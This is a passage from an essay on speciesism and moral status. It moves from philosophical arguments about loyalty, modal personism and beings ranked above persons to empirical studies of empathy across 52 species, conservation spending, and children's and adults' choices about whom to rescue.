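Loyalty to a kind gives reasons only to members of that kind, so human solidarity by itself gives a Martian no reason to spare a human. McMahan adds that Martians might still spare a severely disabled human out of respect for other humans, much as a visitor is careful with a host's cat. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, reviewing a book by Tom Regan in 1983, accepted that members of any species may give one another extra weight. If lions were moral agents, he wrote, nobody could criticise them for putting other lions first.

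If shared humanity entitles people to favour a human over a pig with the same interest at stake, then belonging to the same species entitles Williams's superior aliens to favour one another over humans. Williams could accept this without contradiction, because he gave humans a reason to resist the aliens and never claimed that it would give the aliens a reason to stop. But if loyalty to humanity gives reasons only to humans, it protects them only as far as they can defend themselves. The same kind of loyalty would not have protected the creatures Hume imagined, who were too weak to resist humans.

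How much this matters depends on what loyalty permits. A mother may pull her own child out of a river before a stranger's, but she may not take a kidney from the stranger's child to save her own. If loyalty to a kind has the same limits, the visitors may rescue one another first but may not farm humans or clear them off the planet. The same limits would apply to humans, and killing pigs for food is not much like choosing whom to rescue. Someone who defends pig farming by appealing to loyalty therefore needs loyalty to permit harming outsiders, and by symmetry the visitors would then be permitted to harm humans.

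### Kagan's middle position

Kagan wanted a basis for moral concern that would cover nearly all humans and also give outsiders a reason to respect them. In a lecture described on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he asked his audience to consider Superman. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species, so Kagan concluded that people favour persons, beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Superman is weak evidence because he looks human and comes from a comic. Experimenters have since tested whether children and adults give weight to species or to mental capacity.

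Humans who will never reason are not persons, so Kagan extends his view to include beings that could have been persons but no longer can be. On his view, if brain damage early in life left a man with the mind of a dog, the man's interests would still count for somewhat more than a dog's, because he could have been a person if he had developed normally and the dog could not. Kagan calls this view modal personism because it depends on what was possible. He thinks most people already hold it, though he is not confident that he can defend it adequately.

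Singer's reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), describes the idea as an old one that defenders of natural law hold and critics have already discussed at length. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* questions whether anyone can explain why such lost possibilities matter, beyond the intuition that they do. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* defends a revised version of modal personism but rejects Kagan's argument that most people are not speciesists.

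McMahan raises more specific objections in *On 'Modal Personism'*. He believes people are essentially conscious minds. On that view, a baby who never had the capacity for consciousness could never have been a person, and most people with severe cognitive disabilities lost the physical basis for personhood before they were ever conscious. Modal personism would then protect very few of the humans Kagan designed it for.

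McMahan also asks about beings that may yet become persons. Kagan's official definition excludes them, which would seem to put a baby born without cerebral hemispheres above a healthy one. Including them avoids that result, but then a healthy foetus late in pregnancy might count for more than a severely disabled adult, because it is closer to being a person. Dogs might qualify too. McMahan imagines a genetic treatment that grows new tissue in a dog's brain, so that over several years it becomes a person as gradually as a child does. If that possibility is enough to qualify, modal personism no longer singles out humans.

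If a treatment like the one for McMahan's dog could make a human the equal of the visitors in Williams's story, the human would stand to the visitors as the dog stands to persons. The broad version of modal personism would then give the visitors some reason to count humans for more than their present abilities suggest.

### Beings above persons

Kagan went on to defend a graded view in a book, which he summarises in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. On this view, animals count but have a lower moral status than people. His opponents are unitarians, who, according to van der Deijl, hold that the same interests count equally whoever has them. Kagan holds that a pain of a given severity is worse in a person than in a mouse. Lloyd (2021) disputes whether Kagan's thought experiments support this in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*.

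In a review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Jeff Sebo raises the worry that if capacities determine status, clever people should outrank dull ones. Elmore explains that Kagan answers with a limited hierarchy based on what Kagan calls practical realism. On this view, moral rules have to suit the limited knowledge and motivation of those who follow them, so they should use only a few broad levels of status. Metapsychology's review of the book lists human persons at the top, then animals such as dolphins and great apes, and so on down to insects and spiders.

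Practical realism may keep humans equal among themselves, but it is less reassuring in Williams's story. Aliens with much better knowledge and self-control than humans could work with finer levels of moral status, and would have no practical reason to place humans at the highest level.

Nozick had seen the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considered a rule that lets people sacrifice animals for a large enough total benefit but never lets them sacrifice persons this way. He then described an intermediate rank of beings who may not sacrifice one another but whom higher beings may sacrifice, and he suggested that humans might belong to it.

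Allen Buchanan doubts that there could be a rank above persons. He treats personhood as a threshold, which a being meets if it can give and respond to reasons and so be accountable to others. Anyone who meets it has full moral status. More intelligent and virtuous beings would be more admirable than humans, but their status would be the same. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) uses a similar idea to predict that Gorgons, imagined aliens more advanced and more moral than humans, would treat all moral agents as equals and therefore not experiment on people.

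David DeGrazia argues that the threshold is less secure than this. A trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends. Humans set the threshold above dogs because the difference in degree is so large. DeGrazia thinks that beings who almost never reasoned badly or gave in to temptation would have about as much justification for setting it above humans. Buchanan replies that even the cleverest dogs have no capacity for accountability. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than DeGrazia and argues that people who believe in a threshold for persons are committed to a higher one for radically enhanced persons.

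DeGrazia would rather give up ranks of moral status altogether. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes DeGrazia's alternative, on which all sentient beings have the same status but some have more or stronger interests. On that view, one should still normally save a human before a dog.

Humans might lose political rights, rather than their lives, to beings of higher rank. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that adults run political systems in which children cannot take part. Superior beings with far more complex institutions might claim the same right to exclude ordinary humans. Nicholas Agar fears that superior beings might be entitled to sacrifice humans for large benefits as well as in emergencies, and he concludes that creating such beings would be wrong.

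### Working it out with numbers

Suppose that a cow loses 10 units of future welfare by dying, a human 100 and a superior being 1,000. Equal consideration counts these losses as they are. Proportional weighting multiplies each loss by a weight for moral status, say 0.1 for the cow, 1 for the human and 10 for the superior being. The three deaths then count as 1, 100 and 10,000. A threshold view forbids killing anyone above a certain line for the benefit of others, and adds up losses only when the killing would be of those below it.

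| Rule | Most cows one may kill to save one human | Most humans one may kill to save one superior being | Fewest humans whose rescue justifies killing one superior being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Proportional weighting | 99 | 99 | 101 |
| Threshold between cows and humans | 9 | None | No number is enough |
| Threshold between humans and superior beings | 9 | 9 | No number is enough |

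Equal consideration gives no weight to status, but it still counts how much each being has to lose. The difference in loss is enough by itself to allow nine humans to die for one superior being. If every being lost the same 100 units by dying, equal consideration would give no reason to kill even one human to save one superior being, while proportional weighting would still allow killing nine.

Equal consideration and proportional weighting differ more sharply when the benefit is small. Suppose that a superior being would gain 11 units from some entertainment that kills a human, about a hundredth of what the being would lose by dying. Under equal consideration, the human lives, because the human's loss of 100 units is far greater than 11. Under proportional weighting, the being's gain counts as 110, so the human dies. By the same weights, a human's gain of 1.1 units from killing a cow outweighs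 the cow's whole life, which counts as 1. People who accept this conclusion about the cow can't object to the superior being's method, though they can still dispute its numbers.

Equal consideration does not give humans this protection when there are many superior beings. If a thousand of them each gained one unit of pleasure from watching a hunt, their pleasure would outweigh the deaths of nine humans. The rule also allows someone to kill one human to save 11 cows, which few people would accept. Kagan does not rely only on adding up gains and losses. Elmore explains that he also gives animals rights against harm, though weaker ones than people have. Superior beings who adopted his view would presumably give humans weaker rights than their own.

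### What protects the weaker kind

A threshold that humans meet is the only rule in the table that protects every human person from the superior beings. It would also require little change from people, who could go on killing cows whenever the benefits outweighed the harms. But it doesn't protect humans who never become persons, unless a further argument such as Kagan's extends the protection to them. The superior beings would also have to agree to set the threshold where humans want it, after humans have set their own just above the other animals.

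Drawing the line at sentience would be safer for humans. On Regan's view, beings with experiences and a welfare of their own have rights that others may not override merely to increase the total benefit, and greater intelligence does not give anyone stronger rights. A visitor who accepted this could not use humans for food or research, however unintelligent it thought they were, and humans who cannot reason would have the same protection as other humans. The same view would require people to stop farming cows and experimenting on mice, even though some of those experiments might lead to cures.

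People unwilling to accept that can instead adopt equal consideration, which prevents superior aliens from discounting human pain but lets them sacrifice humans when the total benefit is large enough. Or they can rely on loyalty to their own species without giving up anything for cows, but that loyalty gives the aliens no reason to spare any humans.

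## Fifty-two species compared for the empathy they arouse

Someone who would be upset by an injured orangutan can step on a beetle without a thought. Loyalty to humanity cannot explain this difference, but people may care about other species according to how closely those species resemble them. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* by asking people to choose between pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species.

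### Whose feelings, and whose life

About 3,500 people took the test online in late 2018. Each saw 22 pairs of photographs, with no information about the species. One group clicked on the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, which the authors call empathy. The other group clicked on the one they would spare if both were in danger of death, which the authors call compassion. Three pairs were repeated at the end, and the authors dropped anyone who contradicted themselves more than once. They also removed minors, people from outside Europe and incomplete answers, which left 2,347 raters.

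A species' score is the share of its pairs in which raters chose it. Raters choose one species from each pair, so the scores average about 0.5 and show only how species rank against one another. Someone who loves all animals could give the same answers as someone who cares little for any of them.

The 52 species were 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. The researchers tried to remove some other reasons for liking an animal. They used four photographs of each species and showed only adults, because young mammals attract more empathy. They left out domestic animals, which people have bred partly for their looks, and replaced the famous bottlenose dolphin with a beluga whale.

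They then compared the scores with divergence time, which is how long ago a species' lineage split from the human one. Chimpanzees split off 6.7 million years ago and plants about 1.5 billion years ago. Everything on one branch of the tree of life has the same divergence time from humans, so a beetle, a snail, a cuttlefish and an earthworm are equally distant relatives of ours, however different they look.

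| | Whose feelings do I understand better? | Whose life would I spare? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,134 | 1,213 |
| Highest score | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Lowest score | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Divergence time at which scores stop falling | 611 million years | 565 million years |
| Margin of error (95%) | 518 to 703 million | 413 to 797 million |

Both scores fell as divergence time grew, and empathy fell faster. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop between humans and other animals or between vertebrates and other organisms. The scores levelled off beyond roughly 600 million years, which is about where jawed vertebrates end and lampreys and more distant relatives begin, but the margins of error are wide. The authors also consider a boundary at a longer divergence time, between animals with a head and a tail end and organisms with neither, such as fungi and plants.

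The empathy and compassion scores had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Different people answered the two questions, so this does not show that the people who felt they understood an animal would also save it.

A few species did not fit the pattern. Raters spared ticks much less often than the tick's relatives, and less often than other organisms that aroused equally little empathy. Dislike of parasites might explain this, but raters were fairly generous to the great white shark, which is also dangerous. They spared oaks more often than other plants, even though few people can claim to understand an oak's feelings. The researchers suggest that the oak's size, long life, upright shape or symbolic importance may be the reason.

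No species had a compassion score above 0.79, and humans were one of the 52. Raters who had to choose between a human and another organism therefore let the human die at least a fifth of the time, which few of them would do with a real person in front of them.

### Signals meant for other people

Miralles and colleagues explain the slope with the anthropomorphic stimuli hypothesis. People have evolved ways of recognising other humans and responding to them emotionally. Other species share some of the outward features that trigger these responses, and close relatives tend to share more of them. A gorilla's face therefore affects people somewhat as a human face does, while a mushroom has almost none of these features. They compare this with birds that raise a cuckoo's chick, because there too, care that evolved for an animal's own species goes to another.

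*The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* similarly proposes that empathy with animals may be a psychological "side effect" of empathy with humans, especially infants. It cites evidence that people find the faces of puppies and kittens as attractive as those of babies. On either account, concern for other species could be sincere even though it did not evolve for their benefit.

The survey's best support for the hypothesis comes from species whose relatedness to humans doesn't match how similar they look. Sea squirts are closer relatives of humans than beetles are, but an adult sea squirt looks like a small bag stuck to a rock. Raters reported as little empathy for sea squirts, scallops, and the relatives of starfish as for organisms with no head. Raters seem to have responded to appearance, and relatedness predicted their answers because relatives usually look alike.

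But the authors used divergence time as a rough stand-in for the number of visible features a species shares with humans. They did not measure the signals themselves, for example by counting eyes or rating faces. A direct test would be to change the eyes or limbs of one animal in a picture and see whether people's answers changed.

Humans should also have come first, since they have every human feature, but they scored 0.87 on empathy, slightly but significantly below orangutans at 0.91. *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings* (Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond, 2022) reports a much larger gap among 202 autistic adults who answered the empathy question. They ranked the other species almost exactly as the earlier group had, yet humans scored only 0.53, below most other mammals. The researchers suggest that humans often hide or feign their emotions, and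 that autistic people may have learned from experience how easy those emotions are to misread. The diagnoses were self-reported, and about two thirds of the raters had Asperger's syndrome, so the result may not hold for all autistic people.

It does show that the empathy question measures confidence in reading another's feelings. A person can find a fox easier to read than a colleague and still care far more about the colleague. The original survey's scores likewise do not show that people feel more for orangutans than for one another. When the earlier raters saw a human beside another primate, 69% said they understood the human better.

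### Relatives, lookalikes and similar minds

"Likeness" can mean common descent, a similar appearance or a similar mind, and a being can have one without the others. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, is more closely related to humans than to trout, though it looks more like a trout. Rats are slightly closer relatives of humans than dogs are, but most people treat dogs better. A wax figure of a child looks human but has no mind. An octopus can solve problems and appears to play, though it looks nothing like a person.

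If moral status depends on sentience, only similarity of mind bears on it directly. Appearance is a reasonable clue to the mind of a close relative such as the chimpanzee, whose face and brain both resemble a human's, but it is a poor clue when a similar mind has evolved in a very different body or when an animal expresses its feelings in ways people cannot see. The raters saw only photographs, so they could not correct for this, and the survey did not ask what they believed about each animal's mind. Experiments that vary species and mental capacity separately can better show which of the two people value.

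*Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) reviews other influences on empathy but presents no new data. People can interpret mammals' mobile faces, eyes and voices without training, whereas most fish and reptiles cannot move their faces in this way and insects signal with antennae and scent. Domestication strengthened the advantage of some mammals, because people bred dogs that attend to a human gaze and keep a juvenile look. Culture also shapes preferences, through storybooks full of talking mammals and some religions' protection of cattle. Children who grow up with reptiles often show a weaker preference for mammals, which suggests that familiarity can partly offset a species' difference from humans.

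He also lists exceptions. Octopuses, parrots and whales attract more concern than their relatedness to humans would predict, while bats, hyenas and rats attract less. Ragusa infers that people respond most to signs of intelligence, sociability and readable communication. That explanation fits octopuses better than rats, which are clever and sociable. He attributes rats' bad reputation partly to stories that portray them as dirty and dangerous. If so, culture can cancel the effect of a real likeness to humans.

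Empathy does not strictly require a similar appearance either. In *Nature can suffer, too*, volunteers who reported more empathy with humans also reported more with animals, natural ecosystems and even urban ecosystems, which have no faces. Part of this may be a habit of giving high ratings to everything, but the responses that evolved for dealing with people still cannot depend entirely on eyes and limbs.

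### What photographs leave out

A photograph shows no movement or sound, and octopuses appeal to people mainly through their behaviour. Photographs also do not separate the effect of appearance from that of knowledge, because anyone who recognises a great white shark also responds to what they have heard about sharks. Ragusa warns that studies of this kind often compare good pictures of mammals with poor ones of invertebrates. Using four photographs of each species reduces the effect of any one bad picture but does not guarantee that the sets were equally good.

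Body size is harder to rule out as an explanation. Close relatives of humans tend to be large and distant ones small, so a preference for large animals would produce much the same slope. Miralles and colleagues adjusted for their raters' age, sex, diet, pets and opinions, but not for the size of the species, though they note that the oak and the shark are both big. The effect of size is not simple, however. According to *Charismatic species should be large*, big animals arouse both admiration and fear, which have opposite effects on people's willingness to pay for conservation.

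The raters were also all Europeans who had chosen to take an online test about living things. The authors say hunter-gatherers and herders would need to take it before anyone could say the pattern holds for humans in general. A herder who has watched goats all his life may understand them better than he understands any ape.

### Whether money follows likeness

Unlike a click, conservation spending costs money. It is still imperfect evidence of moral concern, because people can pay to save a species for the sake of fishermen or tourists, and a programme that protects a species may do little for any individual animal. But if people favoured species that resemble them, conservation budgets should show some of that preference.

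In 1994 the American economists Metrick and Weitzman, in *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, examined which endangered species the United States government protected and how much it spent on each. They compared the influence of "scientific" characteristics, such as the risk of extinction and whether a species had close living relatives, with that of "visceral" ones, such as size and whether people regard the species as a higher form of life. The visceral characteristics had more influence. The government even spent more on animals at lower risk. It spent heavily on bald eagles and grizzly bears, and very little on eels, toads or any plants. This pattern fits a preference for species like us, but eagles do not look much like people, and a preference for large, famous animals fits the pattern at least as well.

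More recent American figures are harder to explain by a species' likeness to humans. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the roughly $1.2 billion spent each year on threatened and endangered species goes to salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast. The Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in 2020. Indifference to snails may explain the $100, but sympathy with fish is unlikely to explain some $600 million. People catch and eat salmon, so they have a reason to save them that is unrelated to the fish's own welfare.

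The worldwide pattern is similar. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), a University of Hong Kong announcement, describes a study led by the ecologist Benoit Guénard of nearly 15,000 conservation projects over 25 years. Almost 94% of threatened species received no funding. According to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*, vertebrates received 82.9% of the money and invertebrates 6.6%, as one would expect from the survey of photographs. Likeness to humans explains much less of the difference among vertebrates. Seven species of sea turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened. All reptiles are equally distant relatives of humans, and a turtle doesn't look more human than a lizard.

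Private donors spend their own money and don't have to consider fisheries. Colléony, Clayton and colleagues (2016), in *Human preferences for species conservation*, studied 10,066 people who paid to "adopt" one or more of 29 animals at a Paris zoo. The animals included four primates but no great apes.

| Animal | Adoptions | Money raised | Average per adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramis, a jaguar | 1,479 | €89,152 | €60 |
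| Adeline, a giraffe | 1,463 | €73,550 | €50 |
| Azufel, a bamboo lemur | 345 | €24,005 | €70 |
| Luca, a woolly monkey | 235 | €12,430 | €53 |
| Uyuni, a baboon | 138 | €8,978 | €65 |
| Tegu, a tarantula | 94 | €3,746 | €40 |
| Satory, a griffon vulture | 60 | €5,041 | €84 |

Colléony and colleagues found that donors favoured charismatic species, regardless of whether they were endangered. They measured charisma by the number of Google searches for a species, so this result shows little more than that popular animals attract more donors. Closeness to humans did not affect how many people chose an animal, and the jaguar alone had more adopters than all four primates together. Closeness did have some effect on how much people gave.

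Aramis and Adeline benefited from the zoo listing its animals in alphabetical order. In 2024 Doarks and Arbuckle, in *Predictors of animal sponsorship to support zoo-based conservation activities*, found the same advantage among sponsors of 187 species at seven British zoos. They estimated that an animal twenty places further down the list has about a sixth fewer sponsors. They found no effect of body size or relatedness to humans, although donors clearly preferred some groups of animals to others. Likeness to humans may still affect whether people notice a group at all. But once an animal is on a zoo's list, its alphabetical position seems to matter more than how closely it is related to humans.

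### Beings with no human features

A creature that looked and behaved nothing like a human would probably attract little empathy at first, even if it suffered as much as a dog. People would not notice its distress or recognise it as such. If Ragusa is right, they could still come to care about it after seeing it solve problems or look after its young, and some legislatures have protected octopuses and lobsters even though they are unlike humans. A creature with large eyes and an expressive face would attract empathy more easily, whether or not it felt anything. The empathy a creature arouses is not evidence of what it is owed, and the tick's low score does not show whether ticks can suffer.

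The results also do little to predict how a non-human agent would treat humans. The hypothesis concerns animals whose ancestors had to recognise and care for one another. If Williams's visitors evolved in families, they might have similar responses, but tuned to their own faces and voices, and they might feel about as little empathy for humans as we feel for sea squirts. An agent that did not evolve need not have such responses at all, so we could not infer its sympathy or indifference from how closely it resembled humans. Its makers might have given it similar responses, deliberately or by accident, but we would need evidence about that agent to know.

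## Children and adults choosing whom to rescue

The survey of photographs could only rank species. Someone who would save one person over one dog might save two dogs over the person, or might still save the person over a hundred dogs. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) tested this with American children and adults by varying the numbers on each side.

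Researchers told each participant that two boats were sinking, that nobody aboard could swim, and that the participant could save only one boat. In some questions, one boat held one person and the other held one, two, ten or 100 dogs. In others, one boat held one dog and the other held two, ten or 100 people. The researchers also asked every question with pigs in place of dogs. Participants could answer "can't decide" if they found a choice too hard.

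The psychologists registered their plans in advance and recruited 622 people for two studies. They analysed the answers of 554: 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults in the first study, and 61 children aged 7 to 9 and 64 adults in the second. Most of the people they excluded were children, including 28 who failed both of two simple checks, which required choosing to save a person over ten plates and over ten worms.

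| Choice in the first study | Group | Save the person | Save the animal | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| One person or one dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One person or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| One person or one pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When one boat held a person and the other held 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the person. The paper's abstract says that "almost all" adults saved the person, which overstates the 61%. Most children also saved ten dogs, or even ten pigs, rather than one person.

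The researchers combined each participant's answers into a score, giving more weight to choices with more lives at stake. A choice with *x* beings on the fuller boat counted for log₂(2*x*) points, which is 1 point for one being, 2 for two, about 4.3 for ten and 7.6 for a hundred. Scores could range from −14.96, for someone who always saved animals, to 14.96, for someone who always saved people. Someone who always saved the fuller boat, and couldn't decide when the numbers were equal, scored zero.

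| Average score | People over dogs | People over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Children, choosing for themselves | 0.24 | 4.58 |
| Adults, choosing for themselves | 9.89 | 12.3 |
| Children, choosing for "Mr. X" | 1.74 | 5.15 |
| Adults, choosing for "Mr. X" | 10.66 | 12.02 |

In the second study, participants guessed which boat Mr. X, a character who always does the right thing, would save. A child might rescue a dog out of fondness and still think it wrong, but the answers for Mr. X were close to those the first group of children gave for themselves.

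Children's scores for dogs varied widely, so the average of 0.24 does not show that the typical child valued a dog and a person equally. Children who regularly spent time with a dog averaged −2.26, meaning they tended to favour dogs, while the others averaged 2.40. Those who spent time with dogs also favoured people over pigs less than the other children did. These differences are weak evidence that familiarity with one species increases concern for it and can increase concern for another. Parents who are fond of animals are more likely to keep a dog and to pass their fondness on, which could also explain the differences. In the smaller second study, the difference for dogs was statistically uncertain and the one for pigs disappeared.

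### One choice, two explanations

People differ from dogs in both species and mental capacity, and either difference could lead someone to prefer saving a person. A choice between a person and a dog reveals only the combined effect of the two. If children show a weak preference for saving people, it could be because they give little weight to species, to mental capacity, or to both.

Wilks and colleagues asked participants how clever people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel. Children and adults gave similar answers, so overrating dogs does not explain why the children saved them. The children might still have cared less than adults about cleverness. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether species or something else explained the difference between children and adults.

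Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, used a story to separate the effects of species and intelligence. Long ago, a magical snowfall made some people and some monkeys much smarter and others much less smart, and their descendants inherited the change. Only the smart members of each species could speak, solve hard puzzles and plan for the future. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally and could survive on their own. The researchers excluded participants who twice failed a question about the story.

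If one boat holds a smart person and the other a smart monkey, intelligence favors neither, so the choice reveals only *s*. A choice between a smart monkey and a less smart one reveals only *c*. If the monkey is smarter than the person, *s* counts toward saving the person and *c* toward saving the monkey, so the choice reveals *s* − *c*.

The first study had 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and the second had 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were 6 to 10 years old. In the table, a score of 1 means that everyone saved the first-named individual, −1 means that everyone saved the second, and 0 means that the choices for each balanced out.

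| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Smart person or smart monkey | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any person | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.09 | −0.45 |
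| Smart person or less smart person | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Smart monkey or less smart monkey | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

When the person and the monkey were equally smart, adults in both countries strongly favoured the person, and children did so much less or not at all, so children gave less weight to species. The Spanish results are easier to interpret because Spanish children favoured the smarter of two people, or of two monkeys, nearly as much as Spanish adults did. Capacity therefore mattered about equally to both groups, but species mattered less to the children. With *s* at about 0.2 and *c* at about 0.3, these children should have slightly favoured a smart monkey over a less smart person, and they did.

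The American children's results are harder to interpret. They showed no reliable preference for the smarter individual, so they may have cared less than adults about capacity as well as species. They were also younger than the Spanish children, averaging under seven rather than eight and a half, and their near-zero scores are consistent with choosing more or less at random. But both groups of children clearly preferred the monkey that was smarter than any person, which random choice would not produce. They may also simply have found a super-smart monkey a more exciting character.

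The Spanish participants also made some choices between saving one individual and saving five. When these choices were between people and monkeys, children and adults did not differ reliably, and both groups leaned towards saving five smart monkeys over one smart person. Caviola and colleagues find this hard to interpret. One possible reason is that the children may have cared less about numbers than the adults did. Spanish adults clearly preferred saving five less smart people to saving one smart person, while the children had no reliable preference. The children's weaker interest in species made them more likely to save the monkeys, but a weaker interest in numbers would make them more likely to save the one person, so the two effects could partly cancel.

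### Adults and clever chimpanzees

Jaquet guessed that people wearing glasses that made rational beings glow would still put humans first. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *Humans first*. They told American adults how a human and a chimpanzee compared in mental capacity, then asked them to choose between the two, who both needed a life-saving medicine.

In the first experiment, the humans were mentally impaired, and participants read that some chimpanzees were equally or more capable. The humans and chimpanzees could all suffer equally. When both had the higher of two levels of capacity, 78% of participants chose the human. When the human had the lower level and the chimpanzee the higher, 66% chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee. These figures exclude participants who continued to rate chimpanzees below equally capable humans, but the pattern was the same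 when they were included.

A second experiment added chimpanzees enhanced to human-level intelligence or beyond. The share who put the human first was 85% when the human was more capable, 70% when the two were equal and 53% when the chimpanzee was more capable. In the last case, 29% chose the chimpanzee and the rest thought both choices were equally right.

Capacity therefore mattered to these adults, but it could not explain most of their preference for humans. Kagan had proposed that people favour persons of any species, as they do Superman. If so, most participants should have been indifferent between an equally capable human and chimpanzee. Participants also applied capacity unevenly, with nearly half favouring the more capable of two chimpanzees but only about a third favouring the more capable of two humans. In later experiments, many thought that members of other species should also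 put their own kind first, as Williams's view of loyalty would allow.

The preference for humans that remains when intelligence and suffering are equal may have causes other than loyalty to the species. A human patient probably has a family who will grieve, and may have longer to live than a chimpanzee. The human also looks more like the participant, and the survey of photographs suggests that appearance has its own effect. *Becoming Speciesist* lists likeness to humans, lifespan and wellbeing among the factors its experiments did not control for. To isolate the effect of species membership, an experimenter would need something like Savulescu's silicon people, who look and live like humans but are not human.

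### A toy railway in Poland

Researchers in Poland repeated the comparison using a runaway train and Lego figures of people, dogs and chimpanzees. Participants decided which track the train should take, so they chose whom to harm as well as whom to spare. Among children aged 6 to 9, 58% spared one person rather than one dog, and 72% spared one person rather than one chimpanzee. The percentages for adults were 83% and 89%.

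The gap between children and adults appeared again, with a different task and in a mostly Catholic country. But the Polish children, unlike the American ones, clearly favoured people over dogs on average. Because the tasks differed, it is impossible to say whether this was a national difference.

Both children and adults valued dogs above chimpanzees, even though the adults rated chimpanzees as more intelligent and chimpanzees are much more closely related to humans. The preference for dogs looks more like an effect of familiarity or affection, although children who had regular contact with a dog did not answer differently from the others. When asked who should get a snack, 71% of the children and 61% of the adults chose the dog. They may have thought the dog could not fetch its own food, or may just have liked the idea of feeding a dog.

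### Learned or merely late

Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn to put humans far above animals during adolescence, when they discover how adults use animals and take on the beliefs that go with it. Children in American cities know animals largely as pets and story characters, and few see how people produce meat or test drugs. The researchers place the shift after childhood because they found no reliable change between the ages of 5 and 9.

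The experiments are consistent with this account but don't establish it. A trait that appears late, such as a beard, need not have been learned, and none of these studies tested anyone between 11 and 17. A better test would be to study children in a community that slaughters its own animals. If the account is right, they should answer like adults at a much younger age.

Part of the gap between children and adults may also be generational. Older American adults favoured people over dogs more than younger adults did, and the researchers think attitudes to animals may have changed since the 1970s. If so, today's eight-year-olds may never favour people quite as strongly as today's forty-year-olds do. Only a study that followed the same children as they grew up could separate the effect of age from the effect of when they were born.

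Children may also judge animals' minds by different standards. In *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (2021), 241 English schoolchildren and 152 adults recruited in Britain ranked 19 species, including humans, in the order in which they should receive a medicine. The more pain adults thought an animal could feel, the earlier they tended to treat it. Children showed no such tendency, and they thought that small animals feel more pain than large ones. This may be because the question asked how much an animal would feel if someone hit, kicked or stepped on it, and being stepped on is worse for a bee than for an elephant. But different beliefs about pain cannot explain the results in Spain and the United States, where the story made all the individuals equally able to suffer.

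The English children's ignorance about food offers some support for the idea that children know less about what is at stake. Only 14% of those aged 6 to 8 knew that some people eat dogs, and this group put the dog first for the medicine, ahead of humans. Children aged 8 to 10 knew more and put humans first, as adults did. But 80% of the younger group already knew that people eat pigs, so learning where pork comes from probably isn't enough by itself to change a child's mind, though adults have other ways of becoming comfortable with eating meat, such as denying that food animals have much of a mind. None of these experiments tested whether a six-year-old understands what someone's death does to a family, which may matter more than what the child knows about farming.

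### From boats to behaviour

Participants in these experiments gave up nothing. The boats also held strangers without names or histories, and Wilks and colleagues expect that many children would save their own mother before any number of animals. The answers tell us more about how people rank abstract categories when asked than about how they would act.

About 97% of the English children ate meat at least sometimes, but a seven-year-old doesn't decide what the family buys. Adults do choose their own food, and there is some evidence that their attitudes toward animals carry over into behavior. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that scores on a speciesism questionnaire helped predict how much money and time people gave to animal causes and what they chose to eat. Nobody has shown that a child's choice between two boats predicts how that child will treat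 animals as an adult.

### Whether concern widens with age

In the boat dilemmas, the adults gave dogs, pigs and monkeys less weight relative to people than the children did. Many philosophers and psychologists have assumed that children begin with a narrow moral circle and widen it as they mature, but these results suggest the opposite, at least for these animals.

Children may still come to care about more kinds of being as they grow up, as the old assumption holds. A choice between two boats measures how much someone values one group relative to another, so it would miss a child who came to care about more kinds of being but also ranked them more steeply. Earlier research cited by Wilks and colleagues found something like this. Between the ages of 4 and 10, children came to care about a wider range of entities, though they generally cared most about humans. *Becoming Speciesist* adds that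 in such studies, five-year-olds tended to place more animals at the centre of a circle of moral concern, while ten-year-olds tended to place more humans there and animals nearer the edge.

We therefore can't assume that a more mature agent will show more concern for other kinds of beings. The adults in these experiments were better informed than the children and presumably better at reasoning, yet they were more willing to let an equally intelligent monkey drown because it was a monkey.

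## Rats that free trapped companions

Familiarity may not explain why some American children favoured dogs, since their parents had chosen whether to keep one. In rat studies, researchers can themselves choose which rats an animal lives with from birth, and then see which rats it helps.

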